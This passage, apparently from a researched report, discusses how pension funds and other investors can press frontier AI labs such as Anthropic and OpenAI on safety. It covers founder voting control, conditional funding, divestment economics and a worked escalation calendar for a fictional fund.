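Before Anthropic filed publicly in October, SOC had urged the SEC to vet the coming AI listings thoroughly. Any fund that objected to SpaceX's terms had grounds to object to some of Anthropic's. Like Musk's extra votes, the founders' 50.1% has no time limit. The seven-year limit that the pension funds proposed to SpaceX would, if applied to Anthropic, end the founders' control in November 2033. Anthropic can also use exemptions from the rules on independent directors. Its chair and chief executive are separate people, but they are siblings, Daniela and Dario Amodei.

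The complaints about lawsuits mostly don't apply to Anthropic, because it is a Delaware company. Removing a chief executive also works differently there. A majority of the board could normally dismiss Dario Amodei, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects that majority.

Demanding one vote per share at Anthropic is awkward because the trust's trustees would lose their power over the board. A fund worried about safety should therefore oppose the founders' share and leave the trust alone, or ask how the trustees judge whether a director takes safety seriously. It would need to explain the distinction between the founders' share and the trust to allies whose policies object to every special voting right.

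The offering went ahead despite criticism of the structure, which the founders kept. Business Standard had reported the plan for 50.1% control in September, two months before the listing, so buyers knew about it.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The most prominent public attack on Anthropic before its listing came from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, rather than from investors. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the center released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development.

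The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November, the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures. This mixed group is harder to dismiss than a pension fund with a standard policy on voting rights, but its members had no shares to vote as a bloc or large orders to withdraw.

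The statement had no visible effect on the offering. The shares closed about 7% above the offer price on the second day of trading. They might have risen further without the statement, but a large effect seems unlikely. The statement also came too late to shape the prospectus. Buyers had been reading it since October, and it already warned of misaligned models.

Anthropic had given much of its defence in the same prospectus. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company told investors that it won't slow down alone, which largely accepts the critics' description of a race. The dispute is about whether a company that believes the race is dangerous makes it safer by staying in front. A buyer who had read the prospectus and still wanted the shares would have found little in the statement to change the financial case.

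A shareholder can still use the statement to ask the board to explain a specific decision, the change to the pause commitments. The board could reject the broader claim that the company is "not a safe AI company" without doing anything. More than 1,000 signatures also show the board that the concern is not limited to one unusual fund.

### Investor coalitions on AI

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social and environmental performance, runs the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. Investors in the coalition ask technology companies to publish principles for AI, explain who is responsible for applying them, and assess how their systems affect human rights.

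These requests were useful when made to companies that had no policy, but a frontier lab can meet most of them with documents it has already published and still release a model that no outsider has tested. The coalition has also concentrated on listed technology companies, which gives it a route to Google DeepMind through Alphabet but less influence over a private lab such as OpenAI.

The 56 investors behind the Microsoft resolution on customers' misuse of AI have a narrower aim and can use a shareholder vote to enforce it. An investor group concerned with dangerous capabilities could use their method and ask each lab for the same few things, such as an outside evaluation before every major release and a public explanation when a safety commitment changes. If every lab received the same request at once, none could object that its investors wanted it alone to fall behind.

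### When to go public

The pension funds risked little by criticising SpaceX, because they had no private access to lose and could buy the shares on an exchange even if they angered Musk. The same is now true of a fund that owns Anthropic's Class A shares. A small shareholder in OpenAI risks more, because the company can exclude it from the next funding round. If OpenAI's executives are answering that shareholder's questions and have agreed to a date, the shareholder would probably lose more than it gained from publicity. Once the date has passed and the answers have stopped, it has much less to lose.

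Publicity also has to reach people before they decide. SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May and was due to price its shares on 11 June, which left critics about three weeks to read more than 270 pages, find allies and reach other buyers. The Council's letter went out two days before pricing, when bankers already had orders for far more shares than were on offer. Even the May letter came six weeks after the confidential filing, and New York City published it the day after it was dated, so Musk had almost no chance to make concessions privately.

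OpenAI's investors have more time. The company had confidentially filed its own draft by early June but had not published a prospectus six months later. A group of shareholders could write to OpenAI privately while the lawyers are settling the terms, and say they will publish the letter if OpenAI doesn't answer within 30 days. They would do better to ask for a commitment to outside testing than for an end to the Foundation's control, which OpenAI has promised two attorneys general it will keep.

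The threat to publish will be more effective if the group includes someone OpenAI doesn't want to lose, such as a large investor whose money it wants in the offering or a corporate customer that will put the same request in its next contract. Without such an ally, the group can still create a public record for regulators and other shareholders to use later. It should expect to lose some access as a result, and should decide beforehand whether the record is worth the loss.

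## Refusing new money, exclusion and sale

If a lab ignores an investor's private and public appeals, the investor can still decide what to do with its money. People use "divestment" for four such decisions: declining the lab's next funding round, investing only on conditions, refusing to buy when the lab lists its shares, and selling shares the investor already owns. Selling differs from the other three because it takes no money from the lab. Another investor buys the shares and pays the seller.

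Buyers paid about $93.5 billion for Class A shares in Anthropic's listing. About $91.6 billion of that went to Anthropic, and nearly $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock. Investors have since traded the shares only among themselves, so changes in the price have not affected Anthropic's cash. The shares closed below the $83 offer price as late as 25 November and reached $121.04 on 3 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

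| Decision | Effect on the lab's cash | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the next round | Lower, unless someone else takes the place | Popular labs have more offers than they need |
| Invest on conditions | Lower until the lab meets them | Only a large investor can get them |
| Refuse to buy at a listing | Lower, if too few others want the shares | One buyer among thousands |
| Sell existing shares | None | The seller gives up its votes and its right to see board records |

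Heavy selling can still hurt a lab by lowering its share price, because the lab then gets less for any new shares and its staff's stock is worth less. But a fund that sold $500 million of Anthropic stock would be selling 0.03% of a company worth $1.58 trillion. Investors in a private lab may not be able to sell at all. Notice (2024), a firm that tracks unlisted shares, recorded that Anthropic did not allow direct transfers of its stock.

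### SoftBank's condition

The best-known conditional investment in a frontier lab is SoftBank's in OpenAI. At the end of March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and planned to bring in other investors for $10 billion of it. OpenAI was to get $10 billion in April and $30 billion in December. SoftBank could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not completed its restructuring by 31 December 2025. OpenAI completed it in October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its share in December.

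SoftBank had named a large sum, an event that anyone could verify, a date and a penalty. An investor concerned about safety could copy all four, but SoftBank used them to protect investors' returns, because the restructuring would remove the cap on their profits. Investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024 had reportedly negotiated similar protection, the right to reclaim their money if the company did not convert within two years. No published term of either deal depended on a safety test.

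The deadline may have helped safety by accident. OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to oppose the restructuring, and it risked losing $20 billion if it missed the deadline. This risk probably made it more willing to accept the safety commitments the attorneys general wanted. The effect of the condition itself is harder to judge, because OpenAI's managers already wanted to restructure. A safety condition would often require something managers did not want.

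#### Could a pension fund do the same?

A fund with $500 million to invest in a private lab might offer $300 million immediately and the other $200 million after the lab publishes an outside evaluation of its next model. The contract would have to specify the evaluator, a minimum testing period and a publication deadline. Otherwise the lab could hire a lenient evaluator, allow too little time for testing and still collect the money. The fund would also need the right to keep the $200 million if the lab missed the deadline.

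The larger problem is getting the lab to sign. SoftBank could set terms because it was arranging the whole $40 billion. A lab raising $65 billion can replace a demanding investor offering $500 million with one that sets no conditions.

Anthropic's suppliers had also attached conditions to their financing, and the listing reduced them. Zinner calculates that Google and AMD turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash when they bought shares alongside the listing. Anthropic can now spend that money without meeting the conditions.

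Members of the public who bought at the listing could not attach conditions, since they all bought the same shares at the same price. An investor that wants to make its funding conditional on a lab's conduct therefore has to negotiate while the lab is private. That opportunity has largely gone at Anthropic but remains at OpenAI until the company lists.

### Declining the next round

Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, with five other firms as co-leads, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). In May, Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round led by Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital at a $965 billion valuation. SiliconANGLE (2026) put the total from institutional backers since the start of the year at more than $90 billion.

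If one of those lead investors had pulled out over safety, the round might have closed later or at a lower price, because smaller investors rely on the lead's judgment. A fund contributing $500 million would have supplied less than 0.8% of the May round, and Anthropic could have replaced it within days.

An existing shareholder's refusal to invest more may influence new investors more than the size of its stake suggests, because the shareholder has probably seen the lab's accounts. New investors will usually suspect a problem with the business or the price, so a fund that is refusing over a broken safety promise has to say so, if its confidentiality agreement allows. If it stays silent, the lab can say the refusal was about valuation.

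Refusing to invest can be expensive. The May round valued Anthropic at $900 billion before the new money, against $380 billion after the February round. A fund that declined to invest in February therefore missed a rise to roughly 2.4 times the February valuation in three and a half months. A 1% shareholder that declined to invest in May kept its shares, but the newly issued shares reduced its stake to about 0.93%.

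An investor who refuses new money also can't choose which of the lab's activities lose funding. Anthropic said it expected the May money to support more computing as well as research on safety and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If money became scarce, managers would decide whether to cut that research or the next training run.

### AkademikerPension's exclusion of SpaceX

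AkademikerPension, a Danish pension fund that manages roughly $25 billion for academic professionals, announced on 29 May 2026 that it had put SpaceX on its exclusion list (Reuters, *Danish pension fund excludes SpaceX citing governance and valuation*, 2026). The fund also ruled out buying the shares later from other investors, according to The Next Web's *A Danish pension fund has blacklisted SpaceX*, and the ban covers the outside managers who invest for it.

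The fund set out its reasons in AkademikerPension's *Eksklusionsbeslutning* (2026), a three-page decision dated 4 June. They fall under three headings.

- **Governance.** Musk would control 85.1% of the votes with 42.5% of the economic interest, permanently. The fund shared the American pension systems' objections to his protection from dismissal and to mandatory arbitration. It added that SpaceX had approved a pay package of up to 200 million ten-vote shares for Musk without an independent pay committee.
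- **Labour.** SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas had 4.3 injuries per 100 employees in 2024, six times the median for comparable space companies. A worker died in a fall there in May 2026. SpaceX had also dismissed eight employees in 2022 after they criticised sexism and harassment at work, and when the federal labour board brought a complaint, the company sued the board and won.
- **Price.** The fund expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion and could not justify more than $1 trillion even on optimistic assumptions, so it considered the shares at least 80% too expensive.

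AkademikerPension did not try to talk to SpaceX first. It judged that Musk's votes made the company immune to normal shareholder pressure, and cited its own experience at Tesla, which he also runs. That is a defensible reason to skip the lower steps of an escalation ladder. The fund had not tested this judgment at SpaceX, but the three American pension systems that wrote to Musk in May got no reply.

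The price and governance objections lead to different policies. If SpaceX fell below $1 trillion, the fund would lose its financial reason to stay away, but Musk would still control the votes. Anders Schelde, the chief investment officer, said the fund would have excluded SpaceX "in a heartbeat" on accountability alone (European Pensions, *Denmark’s AkademikerPension excludes SpaceX ahead of Nasdaq debut*). The written decision does not name any change that would bring the fund back, so SpaceX had no specific concession to make.

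AI played almost no part in the decision, which mentions xAI once, in describing what SpaceX does, and does not discuss Grok. An investor that wanted to exclude a lab over safety would have to write its own test, such as refusing to hold any company that releases a frontier model without an outside evaluation. It would then have to apply the test to Alphabet and Meta, which make up far more of a typical pension fund than SpaceX does.

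Other Danish funds also refused, but SpaceX still raised its $75 billion. Velliv announced on the day of the listing that it was excluding SpaceX, citing the valuation, the way the shares were coming to market and shareholders' very limited influence, according to B.T.'s *Flere danske pensionsselskaber holder fingrene fra SpaceX* (2026).

The sums these funds withheld were probably tiny compared with what SpaceX raised. *Norges oliefond ejer SpaceX-aktier for 8 mia. kr* (Lindahl-Jessen, 2026) reported that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which has around $2 trillion, owned 0.05% of SpaceX by August. That stake was worth about $1.2 billion. If AkademikerPension had bought in the same proportion to its size, it would have spent about $15 million, or 0.02% of what SpaceX raised. The exclusion may have protected the fund's members from a bad investment, and it put the fund's reasons on record,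 but it could not have left SpaceX short of cash.

### Investors that buy automatically

A pension fund that invests through index funds has little chance to refuse a stake in an AI lab. Once the index provider adds the lab to its index, the index funds buy the shares, whatever the pension fund's trustees think of the company.

Newly listed companies can now join major stock indexes within weeks. Nasdaq used to make them wait months to join the Nasdaq-100, its index of the largest non-financial companies on the exchange, but it relaxed the rule before SpaceX listed. Anthropic will join on 21 December 2026, just over a month after its shares began trading. SpaceX was in MSCI's world index by 27 June, 15 days after its listing, according to *Space X giver passive investorer hovedbrud* (Nørgaard, 2026).

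More than 200 funds and other products, with over $800 billion in total, track the Nasdaq-100. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) estimates that they will buy about $6 billion of Anthropic, including $4.5 billion by one fund, Invesco QQQ. JPMorgan expects more than $12 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Even on the lower estimate, index funds will buy twelve times as much as a fund that refused to invest $500 million would have bought.

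None of that money goes to Anthropic, because index funds buy from existing shareholders. Their buying still helps a lab go public. An investor deciding whether to pay $83 in November knew that index funds would have to buy soon afterwards, which made the shares a safer purchase. Parekh compares the index funds to geese being force-fed, since they must buy regardless of price.

A pension fund with an index mandate can avoid this only by changing the mandate. If it has a separate account, it can ask the manager to leave a company out or choose an index with a longer waiting period, such as the S&P 500. If it invests through a pooled fund, it depends on the manager to make such changes. Nørgaard reported that the Norwegian firm Storebrand began considering what to do about SpaceX in its passive funds long before the listing, and chose an approach that gave it a little freedom.

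A fund that excludes a company will have a different return from the index. Anthropic rose 46% between the offering and 3 December. If it had made up 1% of an index, a fund without it would have fallen about half a percentage point behind. Trustees may accept that, as Schelde did in calling short-term differences "a risk we are happy to live with". They should agree to it before the exclusion rather than first discuss it during a bad quarter.

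Exclusion also leaves indirect holdings in place. A fund that excludes Anthropic but holds Amazon and Alphabet still profits from Anthropic's growth, because both companies own stakes in it, together worth more than $400 billion at the 3 December price.

### What economists expect refusal to achieve

Refusal is supposed to work by raising a company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors for their money. If some investors won't hold its shares, others must hold more, and they will want a lower price to take on the extra risk. The company then gets less for each new share, so some of its projects stop being worthwhile.

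In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2021) calculated that when socially conscious investors avoid American companies, those companies' cost of capital rises by less than half a basis point, or 0.005 of a percentage point. To raise it by one percentage point, such investors would need more than 80% of all the money in the market. The economists also studied companies that entered or left an index of responsible companies and could not detect any effect on their cost of capital.

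The standard model of share prices shows why the effect is so small. The extra return a boycotted company must offer is roughly

*m* × *v* × *d* × *s* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

where *m* is the extra return investors want for holding shares rather than safe bonds, *v* is the variance of the company's returns divided by the market's, *d* is the company's share of the market, *s* is the fraction of investors' money that refuses to hold it, and *ρ* is its correlation with the rest of the market. The fraction *s* / (1 − *s*) is the extra amount that willing investors must hold, relative to what they would hold anyway. The last term counts only the risk they cannot offset by holding less of something similar.

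Suppose that a listed lab makes up 2% of the market, its shares are three times as volatile as the market (so *v* is 9), and its returns have a correlation of 0.6 with the market's. Investors want an extra 5% a year for holding shares, and a tenth of all the money in the market refuses to hold the lab. The lab has to offer an extra return of about 0.06 of a percentage point a year. No lab would cancel a training run over that difference, even though a boycott of this size would be enormous.

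#### Why a private lab is different

The calculation assumes that thousands of investors can each buy a little more when one refuses, which is not true of a private funding round. Suppose only four investors of equal size can supply the money a lab needs, and the lab would make up 10% of their combined assets. With the other numbers unchanged, one refusal raises the lab's cost of capital by about one percentage point, two by nearly three, and three by more than eight.

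These figures are illustrative, but they show how quickly the effect grows when there are few investors. Real funds often limit how much they may put into one company, so the remaining investors might be unable to fill the gap at any price. A private lab also has no daily market in which to find new buyers for its shares. A lead investor's refusal can change what everyone else thinks the company is worth, but in the model the others learn nothing from it.

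Few investors can write a cheque for several billion dollars, but there are more than four. Ten different investors led or co-led Anthropic's February and May rounds, and only Dragoneer did so in both. One investor's refusal would therefore matter less than in the example. Several would have to agree to refuse, and most of these firms invest to make money from the lab's growth.

#### Leaving or staying to vote

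*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling or boycotting with staying and voting. It shows that voting leads the company to the best choice for society if most shareholders care even slightly about other people, while boycotts do so only if everyone cares a great deal.

A made-up example shows how voting differs from a boycott. A company has 1,000 equal shareholders and can take a precaution that costs it $100 million and prevents $300 million of harm to outsiders. Each shareholder would lose $100,000, while everybody else together would gain about $200 million. A shareholder who values a dollar to others at a tenth of a cent would count that gain as worth $200,000 and vote for the precaution. In a boycott, the company takes the precaution only if refusing would lower its value by more than $100 million. Investors who don't care about the harm can profit by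 buying the shares cheaply, which reduces the fall in the company's value.

This argument for staying holds only if the shareholders can win the vote. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders can decide it. If they care even slightly about the public, the model implies that they will vote for worthwhile precautions. This is roughly Anthropic's defence of their control. If they don't care, outside shareholders cannot outvote them. The three economists found that when the majority is purely selfish, leaving works better than voting, though it usually falls short of the best outcome.

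Founder control therefore weakens the usual objection to selling, which is that the investor loses its vote. A pension fund that sells its Class A shares in Anthropic gives up a vote that cannot win, but it also loses the rights to propose resolutions and inspect board records, which may still be useful.

#### Rewarding the lab that improves

Investors can also hold some companies in a harmful industry and exclude the rest. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier argued in *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2022) that investors can reduce harm more by holding a company that has taken steps to improve than by excluding the whole industry. A blanket exclusion gives a company no reward for improving, whereas its managers can expect a higher share price if investors buy when it improves. The drawback is that the investors' money also helps the company expand.

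An investor could apply this to AI by publishing a rule in advance that it will hold shares only in labs that give outside evaluators access to their models before each major release. If a lab ended the practice, the investor would sell its shares and refuse to buy new ones until the lab resumed it. Such a rule works best on behaviour that outsiders can observe. They can fairly easily establish whether an evaluator had access to a model, but not how carefully managers read the results.

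The managers must also care about the share price. Anthropic's founders have reason to, despite their voting control. Each founder's Class A shares were worth roughly $29 billion on 3 December, so a 1% fall would cost each about $290 million. But no single pension fund could cause a lasting 1% fall in a company of that size. At a private lab, the reward or penalty would come only at the next funding round, when investors set a new price.

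### How much Anthropic needed the money

A fund that refused to buy $500 million of shares would have withheld less than 1% of what Anthropic expects to keep from its listing and the private sale to seven companies. The $500 million is also less than 1% of the commitments that fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026.

| Compared with | Amount | $500 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
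| Money Anthropic expects to keep | $117 billion | 0.43% |
| Commitments due within twelve months | $70.7 billion | 0.71% |
| Private round of May 2026 | $65 billion | 0.77% |

The money from the listing exceeds those commitments by $46.3 billion. To erase that difference, 93 funds would each have had to refuse to invest $500 million, with nobody taking their place. If one such fund and all seven corporate buyers had stayed out, Anthropic would still have had about $90 billion.

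By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic also had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, nearly twice the next year's commitments. Revenue from customers covers much of its spending. In the third quarter it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic could therefore have met a year's commitments even if the listing had failed completely, though it would have had less to spend on growth.

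A failed listing would also have made staff wait longer to sell their shares, and lenders and suppliers might have asked for better terms. A public refusal by several famous investors could have done some of that damage even if the offering had succeeded. There is no sign that anything like this happened in November. Anthropic first proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. It sold 980 million at $83, not counting the extra shares the underwriters took, and raised about $17 billion more than the maximum under the original terms. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, also reported that the price was above the proposed range.

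### When others fill the gap

Those figures support the most common argument against refusing, that somebody else will buy. If investors want more shares than a lab is selling, another buyer would almost certainly replace any single pension fund that refused. That buyer may also care less about safety. This matters most in a private round, where a large investor may get a board seat or a right to information that a less careful investor would never use.

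If the fund refuses and puts the $500 million in an ordinary share index instead, part of it will buy shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which have their own AI programmes. The fund may also miss a large gain. A $500 million investment in Anthropic at the offer price was worth about $729 million on 3 December. The shares could fall just as fast, but trustees who refuse in order to influence the lab should be able to say what influence they expect in return for forgoing that much money.

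A fund may still have good reasons to refuse. It may think the shares are overpriced, as AkademikerPension thought SpaceX's were, or its members may not want to profit from a company they consider reckless. Both reasons hold even if someone else buys the shares and the lab doesn't change. Trustees should say so when they explain the decision, because otherwise members will judge it by whether the lab behaves differently.

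When money is scarce, a lab is less certain to replace an investor that refuses to put in more. Anthropic's compute commitments could make that important later. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion of these commitments by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Subtracting the $70.7 billion due in the first year leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030, so each year Anthropic would have to spend about as much as it kept from the listing.

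At the third-quarter rate, a full year's revenue would be $68 billion, and Anthropic is counting on rapid growth to cover the difference. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. But some of the contracts require payment even for computing it doesn't use. If growth fell below that scenario, Anthropic would need outside money when investors were already nervous, and those still willing to provide it could ask for a lot in return.

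OpenAI may offer an earlier opportunity. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reports that when the company filed in June, it had not decided when to list and said it might stay private longer. Its current shareholders can still ask for conditions in a private round, and large funds can tell the banks arranging the listing what they would need before placing an order. The banks ask large investors about their interest before setting a price, so they will hear the objection while OpenAI can still respond. A fund that stays away without explanation will look as if it found the shares too expensive.

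## An escalation plan for a pension fund, worked through

The pension fund in this example is fictional, and so are its two labs and all its dates. It manages £20 billion and has £700 million, or 3.5% of its assets, in companies that build or back frontier AI:

- £40 million in a private lab, through a venture fund in which it is a limited partner
- £60 million of listed Class A shares in another lab, whose founders hold most of the votes
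- £600 million in listed companies that own stakes in the labs or supply their computing

Both labs had promised to let outside experts test every major model before release. In early January 2027 the private lab dropped this promise from its safety policy, and the listed lab did the same a few days later. Each planned to release a major model that summer.

### Three plans for one concern

On 12 January the fund's investment committee approves a separate plan for each exposure. The fund asks the venture manager and a cloud company for things they can each do, since the manager can't restore a lab's safety policy and the cloud company can't tell a lab's board what to publish.

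| | Private lab (£40m) | Listed lab (£60m) | Backers (£600m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting position | No vote | Votes that cannot win | Votes that can win, except where a founder has control |
| Objective | The manager questions the lab in writing and agrees to report on it every year | The lab restores outside testing, or its board explains why not | Two cloud companies publish the safety evidence they require before selling a lab's models |
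| First contact | The partner who runs the venture fund | The executive in charge of the safety policy | The executives who approve new models for sale |
| Evidence of progress | A copy of the question and a signed side letter | A new published policy, then confirmation from the evaluator | A published requirement |
| Deadline | 12 February 2027 | 26 February for an explanation; the summer release for a test | 11 June 2027 |
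| Next step | Decline the manager's new fund | Write to the chair, then vote against a director in May | File a resolution by 18 June |
| Who decides | Chief investment officer | Chief investment officer; the committee for a resolution | Investment committee |
| When the fund stops buying | 26 February, if the manager refuses the side letter | 1 March, if the board has not explained | January 2028, if the companies have published nothing |

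The fund wants the side letter to require prompt notice of serious incidents. Investors do get such terms when they ask before investing. The FRC's *Preparing for the UK Stewardship Code 2026*, a collection of examples from investors' reports, includes one from StepStone, an investment firm that was considering investing in an American school transport company alongside a private equity manager. StepStone first questioned the manager about children's safety, then invested on the understanding that it would be told of any serious incident.

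The fund holds £400 million of its shares in the backers in a separate account and controls the votes on them. The other £200 million is in pooled index funds, whose managers vote, but the fund can tell those managers how it would like them to vote. The insurer Aegon UK did this in April 2024, when it sent its managers an "Expression of Wish" to oppose directors at an oil company, even though the company was one of its own pension clients.

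The fund's stopping points differ partly because a mistake would cost more on some holdings than on others. Anthropic's shares rose 46% in the two weeks after its listing. If the fund sold its £60 million stake just before a similar rise, it would miss a gain of about £28 million, or 0.14% of its assets. On £600 million, it would miss £276 million, or 1.4%. The backers also earn most of their money from other businesses, so the fund stops adding to those shares but has no plan to sell them.

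### Why the smallest holding comes first

The venture manager is raising a new fund that closes on 26 February, and the pension fund has provisionally agreed to invest £50 million. The pension fund can ask for a side letter only before it signs, and its next chance may be two to four years away.

The lawyers need two weeks to agree a side letter, so the manager has to accept the terms in principle by 12 February. It will want about four weeks to consider them, which means the request must go out by 15 January. The full trustee board next meets on 18 March, nearly three weeks after the new fund closes. The investment committee therefore authorises the chief investment officer to sign or decline without waiting for the board.

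The committee also has to decide in January the minimum terms it would accept, because a popular manager can easily replace £50 million. It decides to insist on the written question to the lab and notice of serious incidents, and to give up the yearly report if it has to. If the manager refuses either of the two minimum terms, the pension fund declines to invest and may lose its place in later funds.

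The other holdings can wait a little longer because the fund can vote its listed shares every year and buy or sell them on any trading day.

### The calendar

| When | Private lab | Listed lab | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Send the question and side-letter terms by 15 January | Ask for a call about the dropped promise | Call the two cloud companies |
| February | Check the manager's reply on 12 February; sign or decline by 26 February | Explanation due on 26 February | Put the request in writing |
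| March and April | Lab's answer due on 31 March | Stop buying; write to the chair; announce how the fund will vote | Tell the pooled funds' managers how it would like them to vote |
| May | Discuss the answer with the manager | Vote against a director | Vote at the cloud company that meets in May |
| June | Ask whether the lab has booked an outside test | Ask the same | Replies due on 11 June; file by 18 June at the company that meets in December |
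| July to October | Ask for an update before any funding round | Work out the independent vote; look for allies | Negotiate, and withdraw the resolution if the company agrees |
| November and December | Receive the manager's first yearly report | File between 19 November and 10 December | Vote in December; file at the company that meets in May |
| January to April 2028 | Check the report against the side letter | Negotiate over the resolution | Stop buying if neither company has acted |
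| May and June 2028 | Decide whether to back this manager again | Vote on the resolution; decide whether to sell | Vote; review the whole plan |

The plans have little in common after February 2027. By then the fund has used most of its influence over the venture manager, and it spends the next year checking whether the manager keeps its commitments. At the listed lab, it starts with a letter, followed by a vote and then a resolution, and expects to lose both the vote and the resolution. It has its best chance of winning a vote at the cloud companies, but a win there would affect the labs only indirectly.

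The private lab could also announce a listing at any time. SpaceX left investors about three weeks between its public prospectus and its first day of trading, so the committee approves a letter in advance for the manager to send within five days of a prospectus. Once the lab has listed and the lock-up has ended, the manager may distribute the lab's shares to the venture fund's investors. The pension fund would then own listed shares directly and could follow the plan for the listed lab.

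### Choosing the order of steps

The fund should plan backwards from the dates it can't move. It bought its Class A shares when the lab listed on 19 November 2026, so it can't file a resolution until 19 November 2027, and the deadline for the 2028 meeting is 10 December 2027. Three weeks is too short to draft a resolution and find allies, so staff start in September. If the SEC has abolished its filing rule by then, the fund may have to settle for another vote against a director.

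Where no date determines which step comes first, the fund should start with the one that is easier to undo. It can pause its purchases of listed shares and resume them the next morning, though it may have to pay more. It can't take back a public accusation, and it could not easily reverse a sale of its venture stake, because it might never get another chance to invest. The fund therefore stops buying the listed lab's shares before it votes against a director, although ShareAction puts votes before decisions about capital.

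An investor can keep talking to a company after excluding it. The FRC reproduces an account by the Arts Council Retirement Plan of how one of its managers dealt with the Chinese dairy company Mengniu. The manager had pressed Mengniu over deforestation and emissions since 2019. In 2020 it voted against the chair and put Mengniu on its divestment list, but kept talking to the company. After Mengniu adopted a deforestation policy and a carbon target, the manager let its funds buy the shares again. The account doesn't show that the exclusion caused the change.

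Fidelity International refused to provide new money even earlier in the process. The FRC's *Review of Stewardship Reporting 2022* (2022) includes Fidelity's account of a €300 million bond issue by the Portuguese insurer Fidelidade in July 2021. Fidelity declined to buy, partly because of the terms and partly because the board and executive team were all men. It later agreed with the company to write to the board. A Chinese group owned 85% of Fidelidade, and Fidelidade's executives welcomed the letter because it would help them press their own board. But they could not give a timetable, so the case is better evidence for the order of the steps than for their effect.

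The fund should also get what it needs from a lab before risking the relationship, so it doesn't criticise the private lab in public until it has the lab's answer on 31 March. Asset managers often cite their relationship with a company as a reason not to escalate, and ShareAction replies that a constructive relationship can usually survive public pressure. This argument is more convincing for a listed lab, which can't stop the fund from buying its shares, than for a private one that chooses its investors.

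These rules sometimes conflict. Declining the new venture fund is hard to undo and may end the pension fund's access to the manager, which are both reasons to leave it until late. But the venture fund closes on 26 February, and a threat to stay out has no force after that, so the date has to take priority.

### When to skip steps

Suppose that in June the listed lab announces that it will release a model in ten days, and its own published tests suggest that the model could help people make biological weapons. The fund should call the lab and write to the board that day, alert the relevant authorities, and publish its concern within 48 hours, rather than wait for the resolution scheduled for December.

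The argument against moving this fast is that it wastes the fund's influence. The lab may have replaced the old test with a better one, in which case the fund would look careless. Other investors may be reluctant to join a fund that made its concerns public before asking the lab about them, and the fund's next warning would carry less weight.

A little arithmetic helps to decide between the two. Let *q* be the chance that a private request succeeds, *r* the chance that a public one does, and *d* the chance that the lab releases the model before the private stage is over. If the fund asks privately and goes public only after a refusal, its chance of success is

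(1 − *d*) × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*)

If the fund goes public immediately, its chance of success is *r*. In the study of listed companies that Karakaş summarised, 13% of environmental and social requests succeeded. If *q* is also 13% and *r* is 5%, which is a guess, asking privately first is better unless *d* is above 71%. These values of *q* and *r* may be too high for a founder-controlled lab, but halving both barely changes the threshold. If a public request were as likely to succeed as a private one, at 13%, the threshold would fall to about 47%.

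In January the release is months away, so *d* is small and the fund should ask privately. If the fund has only ten days' notice and the lab takes a month to answer letters, *d* is close to 100% and the fund should skip the private stage.

The severity of the harm matters when the fund decides how much access and money to give up. A fund might reasonably accept losing its place with a venture manager over a biological weapons risk, but not over a report that is a month late. Severity does not affect the comparison between the two routes, because it makes success more valuable by either one.

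Between these extremes, the fund can shorten its deadlines without skipping any steps. If the lab announced a release six weeks away, the fund could give the executive five days to reply and the chair another ten, and still have nearly four weeks to make its concerns public.

### Signs that a plan exists only on paper

A trustee can first check whether a manager's escalation policy sets deadlines. The *Responsible Investment manager survey* (2024) by LCP, a British pensions consultancy, covered 119 asset managers. It found that 65% had a formal escalation policy and 60% of those policies included timelines or triggers, so only about 39% of the managers had a policy that showed when they would escalate. The managers surveyed engaged with companies less on AI than on any other topic in the survey, so few of them can have tried their policy on an AI lab.

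Another sign is that the investor counts meetings as results. Only 48% of the managers set objectives for every engagement their central stewardship team carries out, and LCP argues that contact without an objective isn't engagement. The FRC found in 2022 that some signatories had reported any interaction with an outsider as engagement, including talks with their own consultants.

Even an example the regulator chose to print can have this weakness. BlueBay Asset Management spoke to British water companies after press allegations that they had illegally discharged sewage into rivers. The companies described their precautions, and BlueBay was reassured. It also encouraged them to issue bonds with environmental labels, which some later did. BlueBay recorded the engagement as "Closed – partial success", but its account in the FRC's review doesn't report any reduction in the discharges. A trustee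 of the invented fund should count the engagement as a failure if the listed lab gives a reassuring presentation and then releases a model that no outsider has tested.

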